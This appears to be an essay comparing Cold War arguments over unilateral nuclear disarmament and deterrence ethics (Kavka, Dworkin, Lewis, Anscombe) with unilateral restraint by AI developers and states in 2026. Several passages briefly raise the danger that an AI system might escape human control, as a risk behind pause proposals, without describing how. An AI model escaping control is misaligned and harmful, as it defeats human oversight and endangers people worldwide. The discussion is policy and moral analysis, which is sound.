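# Unilateral nuclear disarmament debates as a precedent for unilateral AI restraint

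## What unilateral disarmament meant and what unilateral AI restraint would be

Unilateral nuclear disarmament is the policy of giving up all of one's nuclear weapons without requiring any rival to do the same. People argued over it across the Western world from the late 1950s to the 1980s, especially in Britain, where one of the two main parties twice adopted some version of it. Opponents said that a state that disarmed alone would invite attack or nuclear blackmail, in which a rival forces concessions by threatening a nuclear strike. Supporters replied that it was wrong to use the weapons or even threaten to use them, or that keeping them made war more likely, and many supporters believed both.

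Unilateral AI restraint means slowing, capping, withholding or stopping one's own advanced AI work while rivals continue. The party holding back could be a state or a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Like a government disarming alone, it would give up something powerful and dangerous knowing that others will keep theirs. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on what nuclear weapons were for.

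### How deterrence works

Governments justified their arsenals mainly by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would make it not worth launching. The threat is only credible if the victim could still respond after being hit. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, the opening attack, from a second strike, the retaliation with whatever survives. A well-aimed first strike might destroy most of an enemy's bombers and land-based missiles before they left the ground. Submarines are much harder to find, so several nuclear states rely on them for retaliation. The total number of warheads is a poor guide to deterrence, which depends on how many would survive a first strike and reach their targets.

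Those warheads can be aimed at cities or at weapons. Threatening cities takes few of them, because even a small surviving force could kill millions of people. Threatening an enemy's missiles takes many accurate warheads, which could also be used in a first strike, so the enemy has a reason to fear one and to fire early in a crisis. Douglas Lackey points out in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986) that American plans put enemy population centres on "strategic withhold", exempt from attack at least in the early stages of a war. He was reviewing *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) by the British philosopher Anthony Kenny, who thought that aiming at military targets excused very little, because the strikes would still kill civilians out of all proportion to the military gain.

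How much of its arsenal a state can give up also depends on what it plans to target. A government that wants only to be able to destroy an attacker's cities could scrap most of a superpower's arsenal and keep that ability, but one that wants to destroy the enemy's missiles needs more weapons as the enemy builds more missiles.

### The movement from 1958 to the 1980s

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In February 1958 a group of writers, clergy and politicians launched the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which soon called on Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever the United States and the Soviet Union did. The philosopher Bertrand Russell became its president.

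Between 1945 and 1947, when only the United States had the bomb, Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international controls on armaments. Ray Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, defends him against the charge that he simply wanted war. Perkins argues that Russell expected Moscow to give in, and that he dropped the idea in 1948 when he came to think it would not. On Perkins's account, Russell believed that humanity could not survive for long without international control of atomic weapons. By 1958 no such controls existed, and he was asking Britain to disarm without them.

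The Labour Party, in opposition after losing the 1959 election, was the disarmament movement's best chance of getting its policy into government. At the party's 1960 conference, delegates voted for unilateral disarmament, which their leader, Hugh Gaitskell, thought disastrous and refused to accept. Harold Wilson then challenged him for the leadership and lost by 166 votes to 81 among Labour's members of parliament. The 1961 conference reversed the decision, and that year Gaitskell defeated another challenger, Anthony Greenwood, by 171 to 59.

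The cause revived around 1980, after NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. In June 1982 some 700,000 people demonstrated in New York's Central Park. Many of them wanted only a freeze, which would halt new weapons but leave existing ones in place. Lackey reports that the timing puzzled experts, because President Reagan's weapons programme differed little from his predecessor's. Lackey thought the crowds were responding, with good reason, to rising tension between the superpowers. In Britain, Labour fought the 1983 general election on a manifesto that promised a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament, and lost badly. The defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought about disarmament, since the party had recently split and the government had just won the Falklands War.

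Philosophers returned to the subject in the same years. Lackey suggests that most may have written articles because a book required mastering a second technical field. The exceptions he lists are Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American Catholic bishops' letter *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) and his own *Moral Principles and Nuclear Weapons* (1984). These writers disagreed about what the question was. Kenny held that deterrence was wrong because it required soldiers willing to commit mass murder, no matter how unlikely the murder was. Lackey wanted to compare the chances of nuclear war with and without deterrence. The bishops condemned fighting with nuclear weapons but tolerated possessing them for the time being.

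### Four questions inside the word "unilateral"

Strictly, "unilateral" means only that one side acts without an agreement. It doesn't specify who that side is, how much it gives up, on what terms, or whether it can reverse the decision. People who agreed on one of these points often disagreed on another.

CND asked Britain to give up everything. Kenny asked the Western powers for large but partial steps:

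- remove tactical (battlefield) and intermediate-range missiles from Europe
- make substantial cuts to the British and French forces
- cancel all new Western nuclear systems
- scrap American land-based missiles and bombers

Kenny also wanted stronger conventional forces, and he would have kept part of the submarine fleet with a promise never to fire its nuclear weapons. The obvious objection to total unilateral disarmament is that an attacker would have no retaliation to fear. This objection applies to Kenny's plan only if the attacker believes the promise.

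Disarmament proposals also differed in their terms. Gaitskell was willing to see Britain disarm as part of an agreement with the Soviet Union, which made him a multilateralist. A thoroughgoing unilateralist would disarm whatever the Soviets did. Between these positions, a state can follow a conditional policy that starts with a unilateral step. It makes the first cut alone and makes the next only if its rival reciprocates, meaning that the rival also shows restraint without a treaty requiring it.

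Some disarmament steps are much easier to reverse than others. A government that withdraws missiles from Germany can return them fairly quickly, while one that closes its warhead plants and disperses its designers needs years to start again. All disarmament is reversible in the sense that the knowledge of how to build a bomb remains, but the practical test is whether the state could rearm before a crisis was over.

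Unilateral disarmament also meant something different for Britain than for the United States. Britain had a small force and an American promise of protection, and if it had disarmed, the two superpowers would have gone on deterring each other much as before. American disarmament would have left the Soviet Union with no nuclear rival of comparable size. Disarming alone is therefore riskier for a superpower than for a minor power, but it probably also changes more. Each state's steps also had to be judged alongside those of other states. Lackey doubted that anyone could win support for deep cuts in British and French forces while NATO was removing its shorter-range missiles and the Soviets were keeping theirs.

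### What holding back on AI could consist of

A developer can decline to train a more capable model, as OpenAI briefly did in 2026. It can keep training but cap how capable its systems become, or slow their progress by limiting computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. It can also finish a model and withhold it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it, after the model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Finally, a developer can sell a model but refuse certain uses. A commentary in China Daily, a Chinese state-run newspaper, praises Anthropic for ruling out lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and the mass surveillance of US citizens.

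Forms of AI restraint differ in what they limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates limits on what goes into a model from delays in releasing it, and notes that delays do not slow capability growth because the labs keep building. A firm that refuses military work may likewise be training its next model at full speed.

Individuals can hold back too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested and wrote in September 2026 that both firms were gambling with people's lives, as Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. A resignation withdraws one person's labour, and the firm can usually hire a replacement. A firm can stop a whole training run, and a state can stop every firm within its borders. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department forced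 Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Muhammad Amir writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, and that the company said rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability in question.

Either a company or a country can restrain its AI development unilaterally, a complication that the nuclear debate mostly lacked because private firms did not own arsenals. A US law that slowed every American lab would be collective restraint from the labs' point of view but unilateral restraint from China's. The claim that "we" cannot slow down alone may therefore refer to a company or a country, and each version needs its own evidence.

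Total AI restraint would mean leaving frontier development altogether, which the large developers do not propose for themselves. Partial restraint is harder to assess for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear state could ask how many surviving warheads were enough, but AI has no agreed equivalent of "enough", and part of a model's value lies in being ahead of other models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the parallel works. In *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, he likens a negotiated speed limit on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent. He argues that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage, but this assumes that the other side slows down as well.

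Conditions for restraint can depend on what rivals do, as they did in the Cold War, or on the developer's own work. A lab might, for example, pause until a model passes a safety test, whatever its competitors do. A developer can also reverse its restraint by restarting a paused training run from a saved copy or putting a withheld model on sale within days, though it may not recover the lost time or the staff and customers who went elsewhere. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is irreversible because anyone may copy them. The worry about irreversible steps was mostly about disarming in the nuclear case, but with AI it applies at least as much to going ahead.

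The difference between a leader and a follower may matter more for AI than it did for arsenals. Britain could not have slowed the Soviet missile programme by scrapping its own bombs, but restraint by leading AI labs might also slow the labs behind them. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs advance partly by following American ones, for example through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. It also cites IFP, a think tank, which estimates that American labs' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months. If American labs held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and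 the gap might hardly change. These are all estimates, and the article calls the evidence on distillation scarce.

### The charge of "unilateral disarmament"

Opponents of an AI pause have adopted the Cold War phrase "unilateral disarmament". *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Free Beacon in August 2026, ends with the sentence "Unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack." It mainly criticises Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, who had demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development. The piece argues that Chinese hackers had already used a freely available model against Taiwanese government websites, and that every government should assume it is under permanent cyberattack. It concludes that a country that lets others overtake its AI companies loses its best means of finding and fixing its own weaknesses.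 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made the same charge when he said that a moratorium on data centres would wave a "surrender flag" to China, and PBS reported that the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with him.

The argument is fairly strong for defensive cyber tools, which work somewhat like a shield against an identifiable attacker. It does not address the danger Sanders emphasises, that AI might escape human control whoever builds it. The article's other main argument, that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is an argument against treaties and has little bearing on acting alone.

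The label "unilateral" fits some of Sanders's proposals better than others. The draft of his data-centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would be unilateral, because lifting it depends on Congress and not on China. It would also be partial, because existing data centres would keep running and labs could still train models in them. (The Washington Free Beacon says that the bill also covers related exports, in which case it would hold back some foreign developers too.) After the November 2026 midterm elections, Sanders called for legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. But he has also urged Presidents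 Trump and Xi to agree on an international pause, on the model of Reagan and Gorbachev. Anang Mittal, in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, objects that China has no reason to accept. He may be right, but his objection applies to a negotiated pause rather than a unilateral one.

Most people who want AI development to slow down ask for coordination. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international framework. Axios reported that the signatories said competitive pressure kept any single lab from slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that applies the same rules to every company at the same time and includes a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. According to an account published by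 Fudan University, a report, apparently Anthropic's of June 2026, said that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a joint one. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, but this is a form of oversight and does not by itself slow development.

Some opponents of unilateral restraint also reject coordinated restraint, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. A few writers defend acting alone. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need a deal with China to regulate its labs, and a scholar argues in *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China, but it may harm US security* (Business Standard, 2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too.

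Preferring coordination does not settle whether to act unilaterally. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the cooperation a slowdown would require is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. If she is right, a developer that believes its own work is dangerous still has to decide what to do without an agreement, as CND thought Britain did in 1958.

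## Is it wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

When a government sincerely threatens to destroy an attacker's cities, its ministers, officers and submarine crews intend to kill millions of civilians if the attack comes. Kenny and others concluded that a state must give up such threats whatever its rivals do. This argument for disarming alone depends less on forecasts than any other, because it would hold even if everyone agreed that the threats kept the peace.

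The argument rests on the Wrongful Intentions Principle, the claim that if an act would be wrong, intending to do it is wrong too. Most people think a would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack first is about as bad as one who succeeds. The principle also seems to cover conditional intentions, which are intentions to act only if a stated event occurs. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult has decided to commit murder, even if the neighbour stays polite. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that the principle has exceptions, and he answered his critics in a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*.

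### Kavka's Special Deterrent Situation

Kavka imagines a superpower that can prevent nuclear attack, or nuclear blackmail leading to world domination, only by threatening to retaliate. It fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. It also knows that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps put enough fallout and dust into the air to end the human race. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. A party is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

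- It probably has to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The harms on both sides are very large, and weighing them by their probabilities clearly favours having the intention.
- If the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

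To put the third condition's weighing in symbols, let L be the harm of the attack and R the harm of the retaliation, and suppose that forming the intention to retaliate cuts the chance of attack from p to q. A party that would retaliate if attacked should expect harm of q(L + R) with the intention and pL without it, so forming the intention reduces expected harm when pL is greater than q(L + R). With invented figures, if R equals L and the chance of attack falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected harm falls from 0.10L to 0.02L. The result depends on q being small, since the threat does good only when nobody has to carry it out.

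Kavka also needs the moral premise that, when enormous harm is at stake, people should do what the balance of consequences favours. He limits this to acts that prevent disasters involving serious injustice and that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Absolutists hold that certain acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences. Kavka added the limit on risk to accommodate those who would still accept a small risk of committing such an act.

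In a Special Deterrent Situation there now seem to be good reasons for three claims that cannot all be true:

- Retaliating after an attack would be wrong.
- Intending to retaliate is permissible, because nothing else reliably prevents the attack.
- If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to intend to do it should they arise.

### Three paradoxes

Kavka would give up the Wrongful Intentions Principle in its general form. His first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do what one knows would be wrong. Usually an intention matters only because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also changes what somebody else does. Kavka calls such effects "autonomous" because they don't depend on anyone carrying out the intention. If a deterrent intention works, the occasion for the wrongful act never comes. A person can also want to have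 the intention without any desire to act on it.

His second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent could not form this intention. She can pledge to retaliate, but a rational intention has to follow from her view of the reasons for the act, and she knows there would be conclusive reasons against retaliating. A vengeful person could form the intention, so some right actions are possible for vengeful people but not for good people. This conflicts with the natural view that the right thing to do is whatever a good person would do.

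The third paradox is that if a good agent ought to have the intention but can't form it while she remains good, she ought to try to become worse. Strategists had already noted that a defender can make a threat credible by handing the decision to vengeful people or to an automatic machine. Kavka adds that she can also hand it to her own future self, changed by something like a course of re-education. He compares this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. In a variant of the paradox, the agent is already somewhat corrupt and has the intention, so it could be wrong for her to reform.

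Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because a person who acts with justification keeps her integrity. Kavka answers that she can act rightly today by starting a process that will make her a worse person next year. This seems correct, but Kavka was never comfortable with the idea that someone could have a duty to corrupt herself. He thought the principle about intentions could have an exception, which he found much easier to accept.

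### Giving up the threat

Kavka calls the philosophers who keep the principle and reject deterrence "Traditionalists". Several of them argued from examples. Lackey imagined someone who intends to spit in the face of anyone he meets from a certain minority, knowing that he is unlikely to meet one. The intention is plainly wrong, even though he will probably never act on it. James Sterba gave the example of a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot his victim unless the victim hands over some money, and who expects the victim to comply.

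Kavka replies that neither intention prevents a grave injustice, and he changes both stories so that each intention does. In his version of Lackey's case, the man's family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches him, and only his sincere readiness to spit will keep the minority away. In his version of Sterba's, the victim had stolen the money, and the gunman needs it for an operation to save his child's life. With these changes, the intentions look much less wrong.

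But *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) points to a weakness in the rewritten stories. Gerald Dworkin thinks a threat can be justified to the people it endangers if they are the aggressors, or if the threat is their best chance of avoiding something worse. Kavka's stories meet these conditions, since the thief is a wrongdoer and the minority would be saved from a massacre. Most Soviet civilians under American threat were neither aggressors nor clear beneficiaries. American disarmament would have removed their risk of dying from American weapons, so they could gain from the threat only if it prevented conventional wars. Dworkin knew of no evidence on whether that gain was large enough, and doubted that anyone did. He also objected that the United States would be endangering foreigners for their own good without giving them any control over how it did so.

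Kavka thinks it is too demanding to require proof that a policy benefits the people it burdens. Governments quarantine infectious people without showing that the patients benefit overall, and societies allow cars without showing that non-drivers do. Dworkin also replies that deterrence, unlike driving, targets the people it endangers.

Dworkin illustrates the difference with two imaginary devices. One, which he takes from Kavka, diverts half of all incoming missiles onto enemy cities. The other sends half of them back to their launch sites. If those sites are near cities, both devices might kill the same number of civilians. But if the civilians moved out of danger, the owner of the diverting device would have to re-aim it to keep the threat alive, while the owner of the bounce-back device wouldn't need to do anything, because his plan never required civilians to be at risk. Dworkin allows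 the bounce-back device and condemns the other.

Kavka grants that the two owners may differ in character but doubts that only one of them acts permissibly. His example is a person who throws dynamite out of a window to save himself, although it might injure passers-by. But the thrower would be just as safe if the street were empty, so the case resembles the bounce-back device and does not answer Dworkin's objection to the other device. The dispute depends on whether it is worse to use a danger to innocent people as a means than to cause the same danger as a side effect. Someone who sees no moral difference between the two should agree with Kavka.

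### Carrying out the threat

In a 1984 article, David Gauthier kept the link between intention and act but reasoned in the other direction, arguing that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* that Gauthier was challenging the dogma that it is always rational to maximise one's expected utility. Gauthier thought that people should assess an act as part of the plan it belongs to. If retaliation were irrational, rational people could not form the intention that protects them, and they would do worse than people who could.

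Kavka gives two replies. The first is that a trait can be profitable and still irrational, as it would be if an eccentric billionaire paid fortunes to people who had it. In the second, he imagines an offer of a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, to anyone who at midnight tonight intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon, knowing it causes a day of severe illness. Someone who manages to form the intention gets the money before it is time to drink, and then has no reason to drink. The philosopher David Lewis made the point more briefly in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, and that it is consistent to approve of one and condemn the other.

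These replies seem decisive against useless retaliation, and Gauthier later revised his view. Gauthier (1994), *Assure and Threaten*, describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose crop ripens first is about to move to Florida and has no selfish reason to return the favour. Gauthier argues that this farmer can still sincerely promise to help, and has reason to keep his word, because the whole exchange leaves him better off than harvesting alone. Carrying out a failed threat, by contrast, leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it, and Gauthier no longer defended doing so.

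His argument was about rationality, and it needs a further step to support a conclusion about morality. Dworkin accepts a moral version, in which a state entitled to make a threat needs no separate permission to carry it out. But he denies that a state is entitled to threaten civilians.

### Bluffing, not deciding and sparing the cities

A government could keep its missiles and secretly resolve never to fire them. It would then have no wrongful intention, but it would need to keep the secret for decades, and Kavka thinks that groups that decide collectively are likely to bluff badly. Jeff McMahan pointed out that the missile crews would also have to believe in the threat, so their leader would be giving them the intention he thinks it wrong to have. Dworkin answers that the crews intend only to obey orders, but that is a weak defence of a submariner who knows what the order would be.

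A nation could also keep its weapons without deciding whether to use them. According to the theory of "existential deterrence", the possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to frighten off any sane attacker. Kavka thought this was probably true of the leaders of his day, but he worried about a future leader who was less afraid of risk, since the democracies had been slow to recognise what Hitler was. He also doubted that putting off the decision would keep a nation innocent. On his account, a group intends to do something if it has the means and plans to do it and probably would. A nation with missiles, target lists and officers likely to fire may therefore intend to retaliate before its president has decided whether to.

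A state can also threaten only military targets. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan (2023) defends a modern version of this policy. The United States would threaten an enemy's forces and leaders and renounce attacks on civilians, even in reprisal. He argues that technology has made this more practical. Half of the 600-kiloton warheads on the Polaris missiles of 1960 would have landed more than 5,900 feet from their targets. The newest American bomb usually lands within 100 feet of its target and can be set to 2 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

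Kavka had objected to such policies on the practical ground that an enemy can move its most valuable targets into its cities. Sagan admits that threatening leaders and weapons may also tempt a frightened enemy to strike first, but he prefers this risk to relying on threats against cities, which an enemy might not believe. If he is right, a state that accepts the Wrongful Intentions Principle has to change its targets but need not disarm. Sagan opposes unilateral American disarmament.

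### Lewis's doubt about the whole problem

Lewis agreed with Kavka that it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil, but he thought this had nothing to do with the deterrence his country practised.

The paradox depends on a commander knowing that retaliation would be useless. In Lewis's account, a president who had just suffered a large nuclear attack would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how many of his people would survive, how many missiles the enemy had left or whether more were coming. A counterattack on those missiles might save what was left of the country, or it might provoke an avoidable further attack. Lewis thought that launching it could be the right decision, or as right as any decision could be in such a position. An officer who intends to retaliate only if and as far as it would be right has no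 wrongful intention.

He also thought this limited threat was frightening enough to deter an attack. Even a strike confined to missile sites would do enormous damage, and the West had apparently deterred Stalin with an arsenal that was puny by 1984 standards. Forming an intention to take useless revenge was therefore unnecessarily dangerous, and wrong for that reason.

Kavka and Kenny suspected that a worse threat remained in the background: a final all-out salvo in reply to an all-out salvo. Lewis agreed that such a reply could only be vengeance, but he believed that nobody could recognise the occasion for it. American war plans did include "massive attack options", but Lewis answered that planners write many plans that nobody means to follow. That answer isn't enough under Kavka's test of group intention, which depends on what the officers would probably have done.

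Lewis's account of the president's ignorance is convincing, and it removes the paradox for a state that aims at military targets and intends to stop there. It does not excuse a policy of destroying cities for its own sake, which Lewis also condemned, or answer Kenny's objection that even strikes on military targets would kill too many civilians. Kenny also denied that retaliating would serve the interests of a country that had already been attacked. Lewis accepts that a counterattack would massacre vast numbers of people whom he regards as the Soviet government's victims. He would still allow it because he believes consequences override other moral considerations when the stakes are high enough, which absolutists deny.

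### The bishops' letter

In their 1983 letter, as Sagan quotes it, the American Catholic bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament. Kavka charges that they appear to accept all three of the claims he considers incompatible, since they condemn using the weapons, permit deterrence within limits and hold that it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do. He is fairly sympathetic, because the bishops were writing a collective document, popes had given deterrence a limited endorsement, and Catholic teaching puts great weight on intention.

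Kavka's charge of inconsistency looks logically sound. The word "transitional" explains why the bishops did not demand immediate disarmament, but a wrong intention is still wrong during a transition. Gauthier's solution would require them to approve of retaliation. Bluffing would make their acceptance depend on a lie they could hardly recommend in public. To accept possession without any intention to use the weapons, they would have to show that a nation with war plans and obedient crews has no such intention. Lewis's answer would work only if they allowed some nuclear strikes on military targets. Kavka's own solution is consistent, but it gives up a principle the bishops had strong reasons to keep.

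### Where the argument lapses for AI

A company that trains a powerful model may endanger people, but it does not normally threaten them or need them to be in danger. Dworkin's test shows the difference. If someone proved that advanced AI could not escape human control, the developers would be delighted and would carry on as before. By contrast, an American government that relied on threatening Soviet cities would have had to find a way through a perfect missile shield if those cities had acquired one.

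So the argument from wrongful intention mostly doesn't apply to AI. If building a certain system is wrong, intending to build it is wrong too, but the intention adds no further objection. An exception would be a firm that resolves to release its next model whatever the safety tests find. The firm has a conditional intention to do something that may be wrong, and it can't defend that intention as a deterrent.

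Kavka's defence doesn't apply to AI developers either. Nuclear governments could say that they would probably never have to do the terrible thing they were prepared to do, but a developer racing to build dangerous systems can't say this because it is already building them.

Gauthier's farmers are more relevant because a lab that offers to slow down if its rival slows down first is giving an assurance. Once the rival has slowed, the lab is tempted to speed ahead. On Gauthier's later view, the lab has reason to keep its word as long as mutual restraint leaves it better off than a race would. But the rival has to believe this, and labs are not obviously better than farmers at judging each other's sincerity.

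### Putting other people at risk

Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, objects to deterrence because of the danger it imposes on people, an argument that does not depend on intentions. He had earlier condemned deterrence for the number of deaths to be expected from it, but here he also calls it unfair. The five countries he counted as practising deterrence had 1.6 billion people, about a third of the world's population, and the other two-thirds might die in a war between them.

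The usual defence is that everyone imposes risks on others, for instance by driving. Lackey cites George Fletcher's view that imposing a risk is fair when the risk is reciprocal. Drivers endanger one another, but countries without nuclear weapons can't endanger the nuclear powers in return, and the nuclear powers work hard to stop them from gaining that ability.

The scale is different too. Lackey supposes that a nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, would kill 200 million people outside the United States. American drivers, who kill about 20,000 people a year, would take 10,000 years to kill as many. He does not believe anyone could honestly expect deterrence to last that long without a catastrophe.

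The complaint applies to AI with little change. If an AI system escaped control, people in countries with no AI industry would suffer along with its makers, and they could not impose a comparable danger in return. The driving comparison also applies. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average, as many as 400 years of American driving would cause at Lackey's rate. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real probability.

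AI developers have one defence that nuclear governments lacked, namely benefits for the people they endanger, such as new medicines. A Soviet civilian could expect little from American missiles except perhaps fewer conventional wars. Large enough benefits would justify the risk by Kavka's standard, even if some groups lost. Dworkin, however, thought that endangering people for their own good was acceptable only if they could control and limit the power to do it. Voters in the developer's own country have some control through their laws, but almost everyone else has none.

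If the complaint is sound, it supports unilateral restraint, because a duty not to endanger strangers holds whether or not others honour it. When some people suggested that the United States had already contributed to world safety by never launching a preventive nuclear war, Lackey replied that this was like a driver claiming credit for not driving drunk. The reply would also apply to an AI developer that excused its risks by listing the more reckless things it had declined to do.

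A careful firm has a better answer, that its presence lowers a risk its rivals have already created. Whether one firm can do this is partly a factual question and also depends on what happens to the firm in the meantime.

### A cautious developer with a racer's habits

Suppose a developer thinks the race to build advanced AI is dangerous, but also that only firms at the frontier have much influence over how it goes. To stay at the frontier, it releases models quickly, hires people who like winning and raises money from investors who expect growth. Its founders know these choices will probably change what the firm cares about, but they go ahead because they believe the alternative is to leave the field to worse people. This looks much like Kavka's third paradox, in which a good agent deliberately makes itself worse to prevent a disaster.

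The resemblance is weaker than it looks. A retaliator's corruption succeeds as a deterrent when he never acts on it, and q was small in the earlier formula. But a racer's habits keep the firm at the frontier only if it acts on them every week, so if racing is wrong, the developer will almost certainly do wrong. Kavka's moral premise allows at most a small risk of an inherently evil act, so it could not justify racing if racing were inherently evil. If racing is merely regrettable, the developer can defend it as the lesser evil, but this is an ordinary argument from consequences and needs evidence that the influence is real.

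A more serious problem is that self-corruption may well defeat the cautious developer's purpose. Self-corruption works for Kavka's superpower, which only needs its future self to be vengeful. The developer needs its future self to be competitive enough to stay ahead and scrupulous enough to give up the lead when the danger grows, and becoming that competitive tends to erode its scruples.

Kavka's variant about agents who are already corrupt fits real firms fairly well. A developer in the race can say that reforming would be wrong because it would lose its influence. This could be true, but the firm would have the same reason to say it if it were false. Lewis thought that full self-corruption was an artificial idea, and that agents were more likely to deliberately slacken their efforts to improve themselves. A firm might do this by repeatedly postponing, a little at a time, the point at which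 it had planned to stop.

The strategists advised that a government unsure of its will to retaliate could pass the decision to someone more vengeful. Similarly, as a partial remedy, a developer that doubts its future will to stop can give the power to stop it to someone whom the race will not change, under conditions written down in advance. Outside evaluators who can only report what they see would only partly fill this role.

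### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggested that major powers could deter one another from seeking dominance through advanced AI, because each could sabotage a rival's project that came too close to achieving it. The question in this section's title applies directly to this form of deterrence between states.

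A threat to sabotage an AI project mostly avoids Kavka's paradox. Nuclear retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack it answers, whereas sabotage could still stop the project after the threat had failed. Carrying out the threat would then be useful, as in Lewis's limited counterattack. The plan also doesn't require endangering civilians. If a hospital moved its records out of a threatened data centre, the saboteur would have no reason to follow them, so by Dworkin's test any harm to civilians would be a side effect.

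The paradox comes back if sabotage might start a war, because a state might then have conclusive reasons not to carry out its threat and still want its rival to believe that it would. The trigger is also much less clear than a nuclear attack. The president in Lewis's example knows at least that bombs have gone off, but a government watching a foreign AI project may be unable to tell whether the project is months or years from dominance. A rival that doesn't know what would trigger sabotage may provoke it by accident, so it is hard to be confident that the threat would "very likely" work, as Kavka's conditions require.

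Dworkin found conditional threats easiest to justify when the people threatened can avoid the harm, have received a warning and have no right to do the thing that would trigger it. A government can avoid sabotage by holding back its AI project, and its rivals can warn it. But the powers would disagree about whether it has a right to build advanced AI. A state that threatens others for building advanced AI while building it itself is in a poor position to deny that they have that right.

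A state that had already restrained its own labs would be in a better position. It could stop its own frontier work and still threaten to sabotage a rival's, if it kept the means to carry out the threat. A private developer does not have this option, because it cannot lawfully sabotage a competitor. The restrained state would be practising unilateral AI restraint without being defenceless. Sagan similarly argues that in a world without nuclear weapons, states with strong conventional forces could still punish an aggressor.

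## Moral integrity and refusing to take part

Kavka thought that a good agent might have a duty to corrupt herself to prevent a disaster. A group of mainly Catholic philosophers held almost the opposite view, that neither a person nor a state may take part in a murderous policy, whatever the enemy does and whatever the consequences of refusing.

### Anscombe on killing the innocent

In 1956 Oxford University proposed to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught philosophy there, opposed the degree and lost. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She used "innocent" to mean people who are not harming anyone in the war, because they neither fight nor supply the fighters with the means to fight. A farmer is innocent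 even if soldiers eat his wheat, but a conscript is not innocent until he surrenders, even if he serves unwillingly.

When the Second World War began, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments to promise not to attack civilians. Britain promised, but reserved the right to attack them if Germany did. Anscombe compared this to a boxer who sees no reason to keep the Queensberry Rules once his opponent has broken them. She thought the ban on murder was different because it does not depend on anyone's agreement, so it still binds a country whose enemy murders civilians.

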